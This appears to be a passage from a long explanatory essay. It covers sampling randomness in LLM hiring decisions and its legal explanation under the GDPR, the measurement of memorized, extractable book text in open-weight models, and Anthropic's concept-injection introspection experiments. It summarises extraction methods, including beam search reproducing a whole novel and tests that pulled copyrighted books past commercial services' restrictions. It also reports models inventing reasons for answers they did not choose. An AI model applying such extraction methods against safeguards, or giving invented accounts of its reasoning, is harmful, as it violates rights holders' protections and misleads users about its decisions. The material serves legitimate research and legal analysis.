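Many of the smaller effects could be noise. "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the yes rate by 2.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 1.5 for another. For one résumé, two almost identical sentences listing the candidate's skills had effects of −1.9 and +3.7 points. If a sentence occurs once in each of a résumé's 2,000 chains, sampling noise alone gives its effect a standard error of about 1.6 points.

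Macar and colleagues also report that remarks about overqualification were among the most common reasons for rejection. But "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the yes rate for four of the eight résumés. The formula compares a sentence with what the model would otherwise have written at that point, and a hesitant "maybe" might hurt the applicant's chances less than the alternatives.

Counting which sentences appear alongside rejections would be misleading in a different way. Chains that contain "Therefore, the answer is no" end in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning has already determined it.

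The names also had an influence, although race and sex almost never appear as reasons in the chains. Sentences that raised the yes rate were somewhat more common when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man. The correlation between a cluster's effect and this difference in frequency was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. On the résumé where the reminder about interviewing had its largest effect, the reminder appeared about a fifth more often for the Black woman. On another résumé, the remark about speaking Spanish also appeared more often for her, but it lowered her chances.

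A separate regression suggests that the sentences in the chain carried an average of 77.5% of the names' total effect. This figure is uncertain because the regression was significant for only five of the eight résumés and didn't use resampling. Also, if its clusters include sentences that only announce the decision, those sentences will seem to carry the name's effect even though they didn't influence the decision.

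### What the company could say to her

Suppose a model recommends interviewing an applicant in 230 of 500 runs, but the run that decided her application gave a no. The company can tell her that the model recommends an interview 46% of the time, give or take about two points. It can also run her application 500 times under a different name. With that many runs, a difference of six points or more between the two rates would be hard to explain by chance.

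It can't honestly tell her that the model rejected her because she is bilingual, even if that reason appears in the chain. Suppose the remark about languages lowers the yes rate from 46% to 40.1%, as the largest negative effect in the table would. The rejection rate then rises from 54% to 59.9%. If we assume stability, as in the example of the cousin who wanted a loan, the remark changed the outcome in 5.9 of every 59.9 rejections of applications that contain it, or about one in ten, and the other nine would have happened anyway.

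She may also ask why she was turned down when someone with an equivalent résumé got an interview. The two applications could have had exactly the same chance of getting one. If so, as in Lewis's contrastive cases, the only difference between them is the result of the random draw.

### Chance, wording, training and data

So far, only the sampling noise has varied between runs of the same prompt. The company could have made other choices differently, and some of them were close to arbitrary.

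Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, distinguish between uncertainty in the prompt, in the sampling, and in the interpretation of the result. A person who wants to know the capital of Scotland might type "What is the capital of Scotland?" or just "capital scotland" without thinking about the choice. The sampler then picks the words of the reply, and someone has to interpret them. A recruiter might read "yes, for a more senior role" as a yes or as a no. Herbold and Lemmerich insist that an analysis must state which of these steps it holds fixed and which it varies.

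They leave out differences between models, since their framework concerns a given one. For the applicant, these belong on the list:

| Source of uncertainty | How to find out how much it matters |
|---|---|
| the draw | run the same prompt again with fresh sampling noise |
| the wording of the prompt | rephrase the instructions or the job description |
| the training run | train the model again with a different seed |
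| the training data | train it again on more data, or on other data of the same kind |

People often group such sources into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however much one learns about the task, as with a fair coin. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data or training, so more of either could reduce it. When the answer is yes or no, a common way to measure both starts from the entropy of a probability $p$, in bits:

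$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is one bit when $p$ is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. Now train the model several times, and let $p_\theta$ be the chance of a yes from the version with weights $\theta$. The total uncertainty splits in two:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

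The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of the separate versions. The remainder, $I(Y;\theta)$, is the mutual information between the answer $Y$ and the weights. It measures how much we would learn about the answer by finding out which version the company uses.

The table applies this to two retrained versions of the hiring model:

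| Chance of a yes from the two versions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

An outsider who doesn't know which version the company uses would see the same even odds in all three rows. In the first row, the applicant could ask the company to run the model again and would have a 50% chance of getting an interview. In the second row, asking again is pointless because the version that rejects her will do so every time, and explaining the rejection requires identifying what is different about that version.

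Prompt wording fits into the same arithmetic. Suppose there are two versions of the model and two ways to phrase the job description:

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Version B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The average probability of acceptance is 0.5, so the total is again one bit. The draw accounts for 0.85 bits, the average entropy of the four cells. Averaged over the two wordings, the versions accept the application with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the training run accounts for 0.03 bits. The remaining 0.12 bits come from the wording. These shares depend a little on the order, and starting with the wording would attribute slightly more to the training run and slightly less to the wording.

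A model may accept the application half the time because it never learned to judge IT managers, and better training might make it accept consistently. But if every training run had the same gap, the formula would still count the whole bit of uncertainty as "aleatoric" rather than "epistemic". The company can also set the temperature to zero, which removes the aleatoric part without revealing anything about the applicant.

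Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction because it is often unclear and, in their view, irrelevant for many practical purposes. They are right that it is unclear, but the applicant has good reason to care whether another run could help her. Macar and colleagues' study covers only the draw because they used one trained model, so nobody knows whether a second training run of Qwen3-8B would also have put these candidates near 50%.

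### One decision, a hundred explanations

Retraining a model can change the explanation even when the decision stays the same. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert tested this in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* by having CamemBERT, a French language model, classify 10,000 newspaper texts as information or opinion.

They trained it 200 times on the same data with the same settings, varying only the seed, which determined the starting values of the new weights, the order of the training texts, and which neurons the training procedure switched off at each step. They kept the 100 most accurate models. The best and worst of these didn't differ significantly in accuracy. Then they chose texts that all 100 models put in the same class. For each model, they traced the result back through the network to give every word a relevance score.

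How much the scores differed between models depended on which weights the training had changed. Training adjusted only the final classification layer in *frozen* models and all the weights in *fine-tuned* models. For one text of 51 words, Bogaert and colleagues looked at the seven most relevant words for each model. These included only ten different words across the 100 frozen models, but most of the words in the text across the fine-tuned models.

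To measure this, they first tried a signal-to-noise ratio. If $a_{s,w}$ is the score that the model with seed $s$ gives to word $w$, then

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\operatorname{mean}_s\, a_{s,w}\big)}{\operatorname{mean}_w\big(\operatorname{Var}_s\, a_{s,w}\big)}$$

The ratio is high if words differ a lot in their average relevance and the models give each word similar scores. However, it can miss differences in how the models rank the words. Suppose two models score four words. If one gives 5, 5, 3 and 3 and the other gives 3, 3, 1 and 1, both rank the first two words above the others. If the scores are instead 5, 3, 3 and 1 and 3, 5, 1 and 3, the models rank different words first. The ratio is the same in both cases because each word's average and variance are the same. Bogaert and colleagues therefore prefer to correlate each model's scores with the average scores,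 which gives 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

By the entropy formula, the uncertainty about the class of these texts was zero, at least if we count only each model's final verdict. All 100 models would have rejected an applicant in the same position, but nearly every one would have given a different list of reasons.

That could mean the models reach the same verdict in different ways. Or the scoring method may be unreliable, since Bogaert and colleagues assume rather than show that its scores reflect the models' reasoning well enough. They also point out that human readers might disagree just as much about which words make a text an opinion piece. Either way, if a company presents one model's list as *the* reasons for a decision, a different seed might have produced a different list.

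### Where the variation in 12,933 answers came from

Variance splits into parts much as entropy does. If the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, its total variance is the average of $p(1-p)$ plus the variance of $p$ between models. The total is 0.25 whether two models both give yes a probability of 0.5 or one gives it 0 and the other 1, but the variance is entirely within the models in the first case and entirely between them in the second.

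*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) did this for 12,933 chatbot answers about companies, using combinations of 20 brands, eight languages, 15 prompts and three providers. A classifier rated each answer as negative, neutral or positive. Positive answers scored the classifier's confidence, negative answers scored minus that confidence, and neutral answers scored zero. The analysis treated each score as the sum of an overall average, separate contributions from the brand, language, provider and prompt, and a remainder.

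| Source | Share of variance, all languages | Share without English |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 26.5% | 5.1% |
| Provider | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Brand | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Prompt | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Remainder | 69.3% | 91.3% |

The language of the question appeared to matter far more than the company it was about, almost entirely because of English. English answers made up an eighth of the total but received 591 of the 668 negative scores. Leaving out any one of the other seven languages hardly changed how much language appeared to matter.

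The English answers may really have been more negative, but the classifier is at least as likely an explanation, because its developers had tuned it on tweets that included only one of the study's languages, English. The classifier also received no information about which company an answer was supposed to be about, so it could count a complaint about a competitor against the brand. This is Herbold and Lemmerich's third source of uncertainty, the reading of the result, and it may have far outweighed the others here.

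The remaining 69% of the variation can't all be attributed to luck, because it includes sampling noise and the effects of every combination the analysis didn't model, such as a company that does badly only in Polish. Twelve of the 15 prompts were sent only once for each combination of brand, language and provider, and a single answer can't show how much a second one would have differed. Żatuchin's corrected version of the paper omits an earlier attempt to separate sampling noise from the unmodeled effects. The scores are also a poor fit for the statistical model, since 92% of them are exactly zero.

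The shares also depend on what one measures. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same material. Differences in the material accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, but sentiment was the exception among the qualities covered. So an employer can't learn from either study how much of a hiring decision depends on the draw, the wording or the choice of model. To find out, the employer would have to run every combination of wording and model several times, using real applications and yes-or-no answers.

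### Dividing up the credit when the answer is random

The applicant may be less interested in the sources of uncertainty than in her own résumé, and in what each part of it did for her. SHAP, one of the standard methods for this, relies on the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. Here, the participants are the features of the application. The share of feature $i$ is

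$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|X|-|S|-1)!}{|X|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $X$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the result when the model sees only the features in $S$. In other words, one adds the features one at a time, notes how much the result changes when feature $i$ comes in, and averages this over every possible order.

The method assumes that $v(S)$ is a fixed number. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what happens when it isn't. Suppose the application has only two features, experience and languages:

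| What the model sees | Yes rate | Answer in one run |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.20 | no |
| experience only | 0.60 | yes |
| languages only | 0.10 | no |
| both | 0.46 | no |

Experience raises the yes rate by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.36 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.38. The Shapley value of languages is −0.12. The two values add up to 0.26, the difference in yes rate between the full application and the empty one. Shapley's *efficiency* property guarantees this.

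If we use the single runs instead, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, experience gets 0.5 and languages get −0.5. If the last run had given a yes, experience would have received 1 and languages 0. One random draw therefore determines whether the applicant's knowledge of Spanish counts as a serious handicap or as irrelevant.

The values can also fail to add up to the difference between the results for the full and the empty application. A simple program runs the model again every time the formula needs a result, so the same combination of features can give a yes in one place and a no in another. Suppose experience gets 0.5 as before, and the program then reruns everything to calculate the value for languages. If "experience only" now gives a no and the other answers stay the same, languages get 0. The values then add up to 0.5, even though the model answered no to both the full and the empty application.

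Naudot and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is to store the first answer for each combination and reuse it, which restores efficiency and saves time. They warn that this can make the model look less random than it is. In the example, the values of 0.5 and −0.5 pass all of Shapley's tests, but a second set of stored runs might give completely different values. The other is to run the model many times for each combination and average the results. This makes the values more stable, but they still won't add up exactly if the program draws new averages each time.

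Combining the remedies, by averaging first and then storing the averages, gives values that add up and are close to the true ones. With 500 runs per combination, the standard error for experience would be about 0.02, compared with 0.43 for single runs.

The obstacle is the number of runs required, since the number of combinations doubles with every feature. Ten features make 1,024 combinations, which take about half a million runs for one applicant. Naudot and colleagues also try two shortcuts that are faster but violate efficiency. *Leave-one-out* removes one feature at a time from the full application, and a *sliding window* considers combinations only among neighbouring features.

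In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini was asked to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The stored version was the most consistently close to the full calculation, while leave-one-out fluctuated most. The test provides little evidence about accuracy, because the full calculation used as the standard also relied on fresh random draws. Each answer was also measured by its similarity to one sampled answer, so an unusual first answer would have affected all the scores.

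Averaging over runs improves the explanation, but it then explains her 46% chance of acceptance rather than the "no" she received. The −0.12 for languages is a contribution to that chance.

### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, interpreted this right in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

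A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the information she was entitled to, and the court enforcing that ruling asked what the company had to tell her.

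According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The applicant must be able to understand which of her data it used and how, well enough to challenge the decision. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

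Whether a hiring model falls under these rules depends on what the employer does with its answer. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a probability score as a decision in its own right because banks relied heavily on it and a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A hiring model's rejection would presumably count too if recruiters almost always followed it. It would not count if a recruiter read every application and made up her own mind. The judgment also quotes a passage of the GDPR that lists suitable safeguards, including human intervention, an explanation of the decision reached and the right to challenge it.

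The court wasn't considering sampled outputs, and nothing in the press release suggests that Dun & Bradstreet's assessment involved a random draw. Applying the ruling to our applicant therefore requires interpretation.

Explaining how factors affect decisions on average, such as "experience helps and seniority hurts", probably isn't enough. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the court as requiring an explanation of how the company used "the personal data concerning that person" to obtain a specific result. The Austrian customer could have learned that good credit scores favour approval and still not known why the operator refused her.

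Averages over many runs of the applicant's own résumé come much closer. They show which of her data made a difference and in which direction. They also fit the court's suggestion about different data, although that suggestion is ambiguous when the output is random. The company can say that leaving out her languages would raise her chances from 46% to 60%. Whether leaving them out would have turned this particular "no" into a "yes" depends on the noise model, unless someone recorded the sampling noise.

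An explanation with the right averages would still be incomplete if it left out the random draw, because the draw was part of the procedure the company applied. The draw may also be the most useful thing for her to know about. If she learns that the model would have invited her in 46% of runs, she has a strong argument for asking a human to look at her application. Giving her the seed and the sampler's arithmetic would presumably fail the court's test for the same reason that giving her a bare algorithm would.

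Employers could avoid much of the difficulty by running each application many times and going with the majority. An applicant with a true yes rate of 46% would then get a "no" about 99% of the time with 1,001 runs, and 79% of the time with 101. The averages would explain the decision itself, since her rate was below the threshold and the company could show what had lowered it. A different training run might still have put her rate above the threshold.

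## A passage copied from a book: memory or luck?

The employer could learn the applicant's 46% only by running the hiring model hundreds of times. But when an output matches a published text word for word, anyone with access to the model's weights can directly calculate how likely the model was to produce it, and that probability is evidence about what caused the match.

Suppose a user types half a paragraph from a novel, and a language model continues with the next 50 tokens exactly as printed. The model may have *memorized* the passage, meaning that training stored it in some form in the model's weights. The sampler may also have picked the author's words by luck. Or the passage may be so predictable that any good language model would have written it.

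### The probability of a passage

To get the probability, one feeds the network the half paragraph together with the printed continuation. In a single pass and without any random draws, it computes a next-token distribution at every position. As for any text, multiplying the probabilities of the printed tokens gives the probability of the passage:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

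For example, if every token has the same probability:

| Probability of each token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9 in 10<sup>16</sup> |

A novelist has a choice at almost every word. A model that had learned only the general patterns of novels would spread its probability over many of these choices, and even a probability of 0.5 for each token the novelist actually used would be remarkably high. If the network assigns 0.98 to each token in a 50-token passage of distinctive prose, the best explanation is that its training data contained the passage.

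This also makes a single match informative. If the passage has a probability of 0.36 when memorized and 9 in 10<sup>16</sup> otherwise, a single output containing it favours memorization over luck by about 400 trillion to one. But the second number is a guess until somebody measures how well models predict comparable prose that was not in their training data.

### Texts the model never saw

A model can assign a passage a high probability without having memorized it. If the prompt is "Repeat after me" followed by a sentence from a novel, a chatbot will return the sentence whether or not it has seen the novel. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried this with 3,000 passages from a model's training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model repeated both kinds equally often.

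They also found the problem in a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given text. The method worked on the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing "100% of the shots you don't take", but it worked just as well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

They therefore compare passages from the training data with similar ones that the model can't have seen. For OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, they used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the data and 5,000 from later entries. The model received the 50 tokens of each passage and continued each one using greedy decoding.

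| Length of the continuation | Exact matches, seen passages | Rate to expect without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the 10-token matches are therefore not evidence of memorization. The 0.04% figure is based on a single match, and that text turned out to be in the training data.

To judge an individual passage, they compare its probability with those of $N$ unseen passages:

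$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

If none of 5,000 unseen passages reaches the score, the p-value is 1/5,001, which means an unseen passage would score this high only 0.02% of the time. That rate applies to each passage tested, so testing 60,000 passages from an unseen book at this level should produce about 12 false alarms.

### How many attempts it takes

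The older test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a training text and checks whether the greedy continuation matches the rest. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show a passage that this test misses. Pythia 12B gets the first 36 tokens right, but the next correct token is ranked second, so the greedy continuation diverges from the passage. Sampling produces the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six runs.

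They propose asking how likely a passage is to appear at least once in $n$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A passage with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance within about 3,000. Hayes and colleagues confirmed the formula behind these percentages by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 texts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to diffusion language models.

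Memory and luck can therefore both be part of the explanation. If the model had not been trained on the passage, the probability of producing it might have been 10<sup>−20</sup> instead of 0.001, so memorization explains why the passage was a realistic possibility. But 999 runs out of 1,000 would have produced something else, and only the random draw explains why the passage appeared in this one.

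### Two hundred books

The most detailed measurements come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta, among others, used for training. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of a book, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly, with top-k sampling at temperature 1. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

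Most models had memorized little of most books. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 passed the test, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984* did. The table shows how much of two other books lies in passages above a given probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
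| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The windows overlap, so each word has many chances to fall inside a successful one. This could inflate the percentages, but the same procedure yielded almost nothing for unseen books. For a novel published in 2025, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability below 10<sup>−15</sup>, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations.

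In a second check, they tested Phi 4, whose developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, on a book from Books3. It passed in only four places, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from a speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably memorized these from other sources. A match can therefore be due to memorization without showing that the developer trained on that book.

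In these tests, the researchers still had to supply 50 tokens of the book each time. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter* and used *beam search*, a deterministic method that follows several promising continuations at once and looks for the most probable text. The model produced the entire book, with a 99.2% match to the original.

The threshold of 0.1% is deliberately strict because researchers in this field would rather miss a memorized passage than claim one wrongly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later set a much lower threshold by pairing books from the training data with newer books by the same authors. For instance, they compared *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel, after removing the prequel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. For Llama 3.1 70B, no remaining passage in the four newer books had a probability above a limit that ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup>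 to 10<sup>−21</sup>, depending on the book.

By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The limit is fragile because it rests on the best-scoring passage of a single book, but 55.6% of the novel still passes when the limit is raised 100,000-fold.

Most of this memorized text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> needs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* one could expect to extract word for word falls to 12.3%.

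### One output out of thirty thousand

People share a copied passage because it is striking, and they usually leave out the outputs they discarded. The passage may have been the model's first output or the best of several thousand attempts.

A long match is good evidence of memorization even if somebody searched hard for it. If a model that hasn't memorized a passage of 50 distinctive tokens has a 10<sup>−16</sup> chance of producing it, a million attempts raise the chance of a lucky match only to one in ten billion. But the search does undermine any claim about how often the model copies. One success in one attempt would be surprising if the passage's probability were below 5%, whereas one success in 30,000 attempts suggests a probability of about 0.003%.

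Selection undermines both claims when the match is short. If a phrase like "two cups on the table" appears by coincidence in one of every 10,000 generated texts, it has a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of 30,000 texts.

This question is part of the dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Mireshghallah, Ginsburg and Chakrabarty. Cooper (2026) describes the method in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The researchers gave three models extra training on some books, then tested them on others. They cut each test book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. Each model then wrote 100 passages from every summary, each as long as the original excerpt. This produced about 30,000 passages per model for a typical book. Every run of five or more words that matched text anywhere in the book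 counted towards its "coverage", which reached 85–90% for some books.

Cooper objects that the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and that the summaries reveal too much. A model told that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized anything. The paper removed matches that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, but that filter wouldn't catch this one.

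It also didn't test books published after the models' training. One of its comparisons suggests that the background level of coverage is high. GPT-4o covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* after extra training on artificial stories instead of real books. The model may have memorized parts of this novel, so that figure isn't a pure error rate, but it makes coverage of 20% or 30% hard to interpret.

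Cooper helped develop competing measures, so this is one side of the argument. In the note, Cooper accepts that the longest matches, one of them about 460 words, are real extraction, but objects to the coverage figures and to the suggestion that such output could replace the books. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o texts alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 per book, and a reader would need the book itself to put the fragments in order.

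Before a copied passage can support a claim about a model, whoever presents it should disclose:

- the full prompt, including any instructions, excerpts or summaries that came from the book
- the exact model, and any extra training it received
- the sampling settings, because they change the probability of the passage
- the number of attempts, counting every prompt and passage tried, and how they chose the one they show
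- what counted as a match, and how often the same procedure finds one in texts the model never saw

Cooper wrote the note because people involved in copyright lawsuits, or considering one, wanted to cite the coverage figures as evidence.

### Does the model contain a copy?

If a model prints a page of a novel, the output can infringe copyright. Whether the model itself is an infringing copy is a separate question with larger consequences. If it is, the model could infringe even if it never printed the page, every download of an open model would create another copy, and a court could order the model destroyed.

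*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) examines this question under US law. A copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a moment. A compressed photo qualifies because it yields the same imperfect picture every time. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet*, but only if somebody types it in, so nobody would say that Word contains *Hamlet*. Language models fall between these two cases.

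They expect courts to ask how easily someone can extract a work from a model. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*.

The difficult case is a text that appears once in 1,000 attempts. One argument is that it probably isn't a copy, because the other 999 outputs would then also have to be in the model, and a model can't store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. The opposing argument is that if each of the other outputs had a probability of one in 100 million, the copied text would be 100,000 times as likely as any of them, which distinguishes it from a text the model merely could have written.

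The test result also depends on how one generates the text. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be the most probable continuation of its length. With the same weights, sampling would then produce it about once in 1,000 runs, and beam search would produce it every time. A model that the test found to contain no copy could therefore be found to contain one when someone uses a better search method.

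Even a copy might not make the developer liable. A court could treat text that users can hardly ever obtain as too trivial to count, or as fair use, which US trial courts have accepted for training in some cases. By mid-2026, US courts had not decided whether a model can be a copy. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal, while a London court ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. (Lemley has represented AI developers in several such lawsuits but had no clients as of July 2026.)

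The measurements contradict the general descriptions of language models given by both authors who sue and developers. The authors describe the models as giant copying machines that store their books and recombine them. Developers reply that the weights hold only statistical correlations and that memorization is a rare bug. The low average of 0.6% does not defend a developer against a claim by the owner of *1984*, since copyright protects individual works. But citing *Harry Potter* as typical of what models do with books is another case of selection. Half of the 200 books were chosen deliberately, many of them popular, and even so most had less than 2% of their text in extractable passages.

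A better argument for developers is that researchers obtain these results by feeding a model text from the book. According to Lemley and Cooper, it is poorly understood how often ordinary users receive copied text without asking for it. Commercial services also try to block such output. Rights holders can answer that these safeguards don't always work. Lemley and Cooper cite tests that extracted copyrighted books from four commercial services, two of them without any special tricks to get around the restrictions.

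The variation between books is also a problem for lawsuits on behalf of all authors. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the first named plaintiff in one such case against Meta. Llama's training data included his novel, but each of the 14 models had less than 0.4% of it in extractable passages.

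## A model asked why it gave its answer

The methods so far examine a model from outside, by calculating its probabilities or running it again. Most users simply ask the model why it gave its answer. It usually replies fluently, because its training data contains many examples of people explaining themselves. It is harder to find out whether the reply depends on anything that happened inside the model when it produced the answer.

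Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran several experiments on this question. Anthropic announced them in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes them in full.

### A word the model didn't choose

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 reads a sentence and has to say the word that comes to mind. Lindsey fills in the model's reply himself with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", then asks whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

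The model could reach this verdict in two ways. It could reprocess the sentence and work out that bread is an odd association, or it could use the predictions for its reply that it computed while first processing the sentence. These predictions are contained in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, which later steps can still use.

To find out which, Lindsey changed the activations but not the text. He recorded the model's activations when it was about to talk about bread, subtracted the average for many other words, and added the difference to the activations on the sentence, before the placed word. He calls this *concept injection*. If the model relied only on the text, it should still have disowned "bread". But across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, it apologised significantly less often, and in the examples Lindsey prints it claims the word as its own.

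The model also invented reasons for having thought of the word. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, it noticed that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

Three controls narrow down the explanation:

- Lindsey also injected a random other word, to see if any disturbance would have the same effect. He measured the fall in apologies against this control or against runs with no injection, whichever had fewer apologies.
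- Injecting "bread" only after the reply, while the model read the question about the accident, had no similar effect.
- He had the model copy out the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten the text.

The injection worked only in a range of layers around the middle of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

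The paper's success rate of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Lindsey injected a concept and asked the model if it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about a fifth of trials, and they made no false reports when he injected nothing. That test worked best when he injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the network, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

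The copying control shows that the injection left the words of the sentence intact, but it may still have changed what the sentence seemed to be about. If the sentence now seemed to hint at bread, a model rereading it might find "bread" a natural association without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey accepts that there is a spectrum between the two strategies.

### What the model never receives

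Suppose nobody had tampered with the reply and the sampler had drawn "bread" despite its tiny probability. The network would receive the same text as in the experiment, because its input includes each chosen token but not the random number used to choose it. Apart from rounding, its activations would be the same, and so would the probability that it calls the word an accident.

Through introspection, a model can at best estimate the probability that it sampled a word itself rather than having it inserted by someone else. Suppose a model answers "blue" with probability 0.7 and "purple" with probability 0.1. We let it answer freely in half of all conversations, and in the other half we replace its answer with one of ten colours, including these two, chosen at random. If the transcript contains "blue", the odds are 7 to 1 that the model chose it. If it contains "purple", the odds are even, and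 a model that knew its own probabilities perfectly could still only guess.

In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), experimenters secretly replace a word in a model's reply. A jury of AI judges then records separately whether the model calls the word strange and whether it says that somebody replaced it. An unlikely draw would justify calling the word strange, but not saying that somebody replaced it.

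The model may at least be able to detect that "purple" was unlikely. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the activations of Llama-3.1-70B track the *surprise* of the latest token, the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given that token. Surprise is 0.36 for "blue" and 2.3 for "purple". When they pushed the activations towards higher surprise, the model's next predictions became less certain, so the network also uses this information.

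Before an answer is sampled, a model may not have made a choice that it could report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model sees ten numbered options and must "secretly choose" one. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When the researchers later asked the model which option it had chosen, the answers were spread over the ten options. If they first put a particular secret choice into the model's context, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

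Once the sampler had picked an option, the model kept it in about 99% of continuations and gave reasons that fitted it. Those reasons can't describe how the model came to prefer option 4 to option 7, because another run from the same state would have given reasons for option 7. However, when the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason in advance, the model gave that reason, so it can report a reason when one exists.

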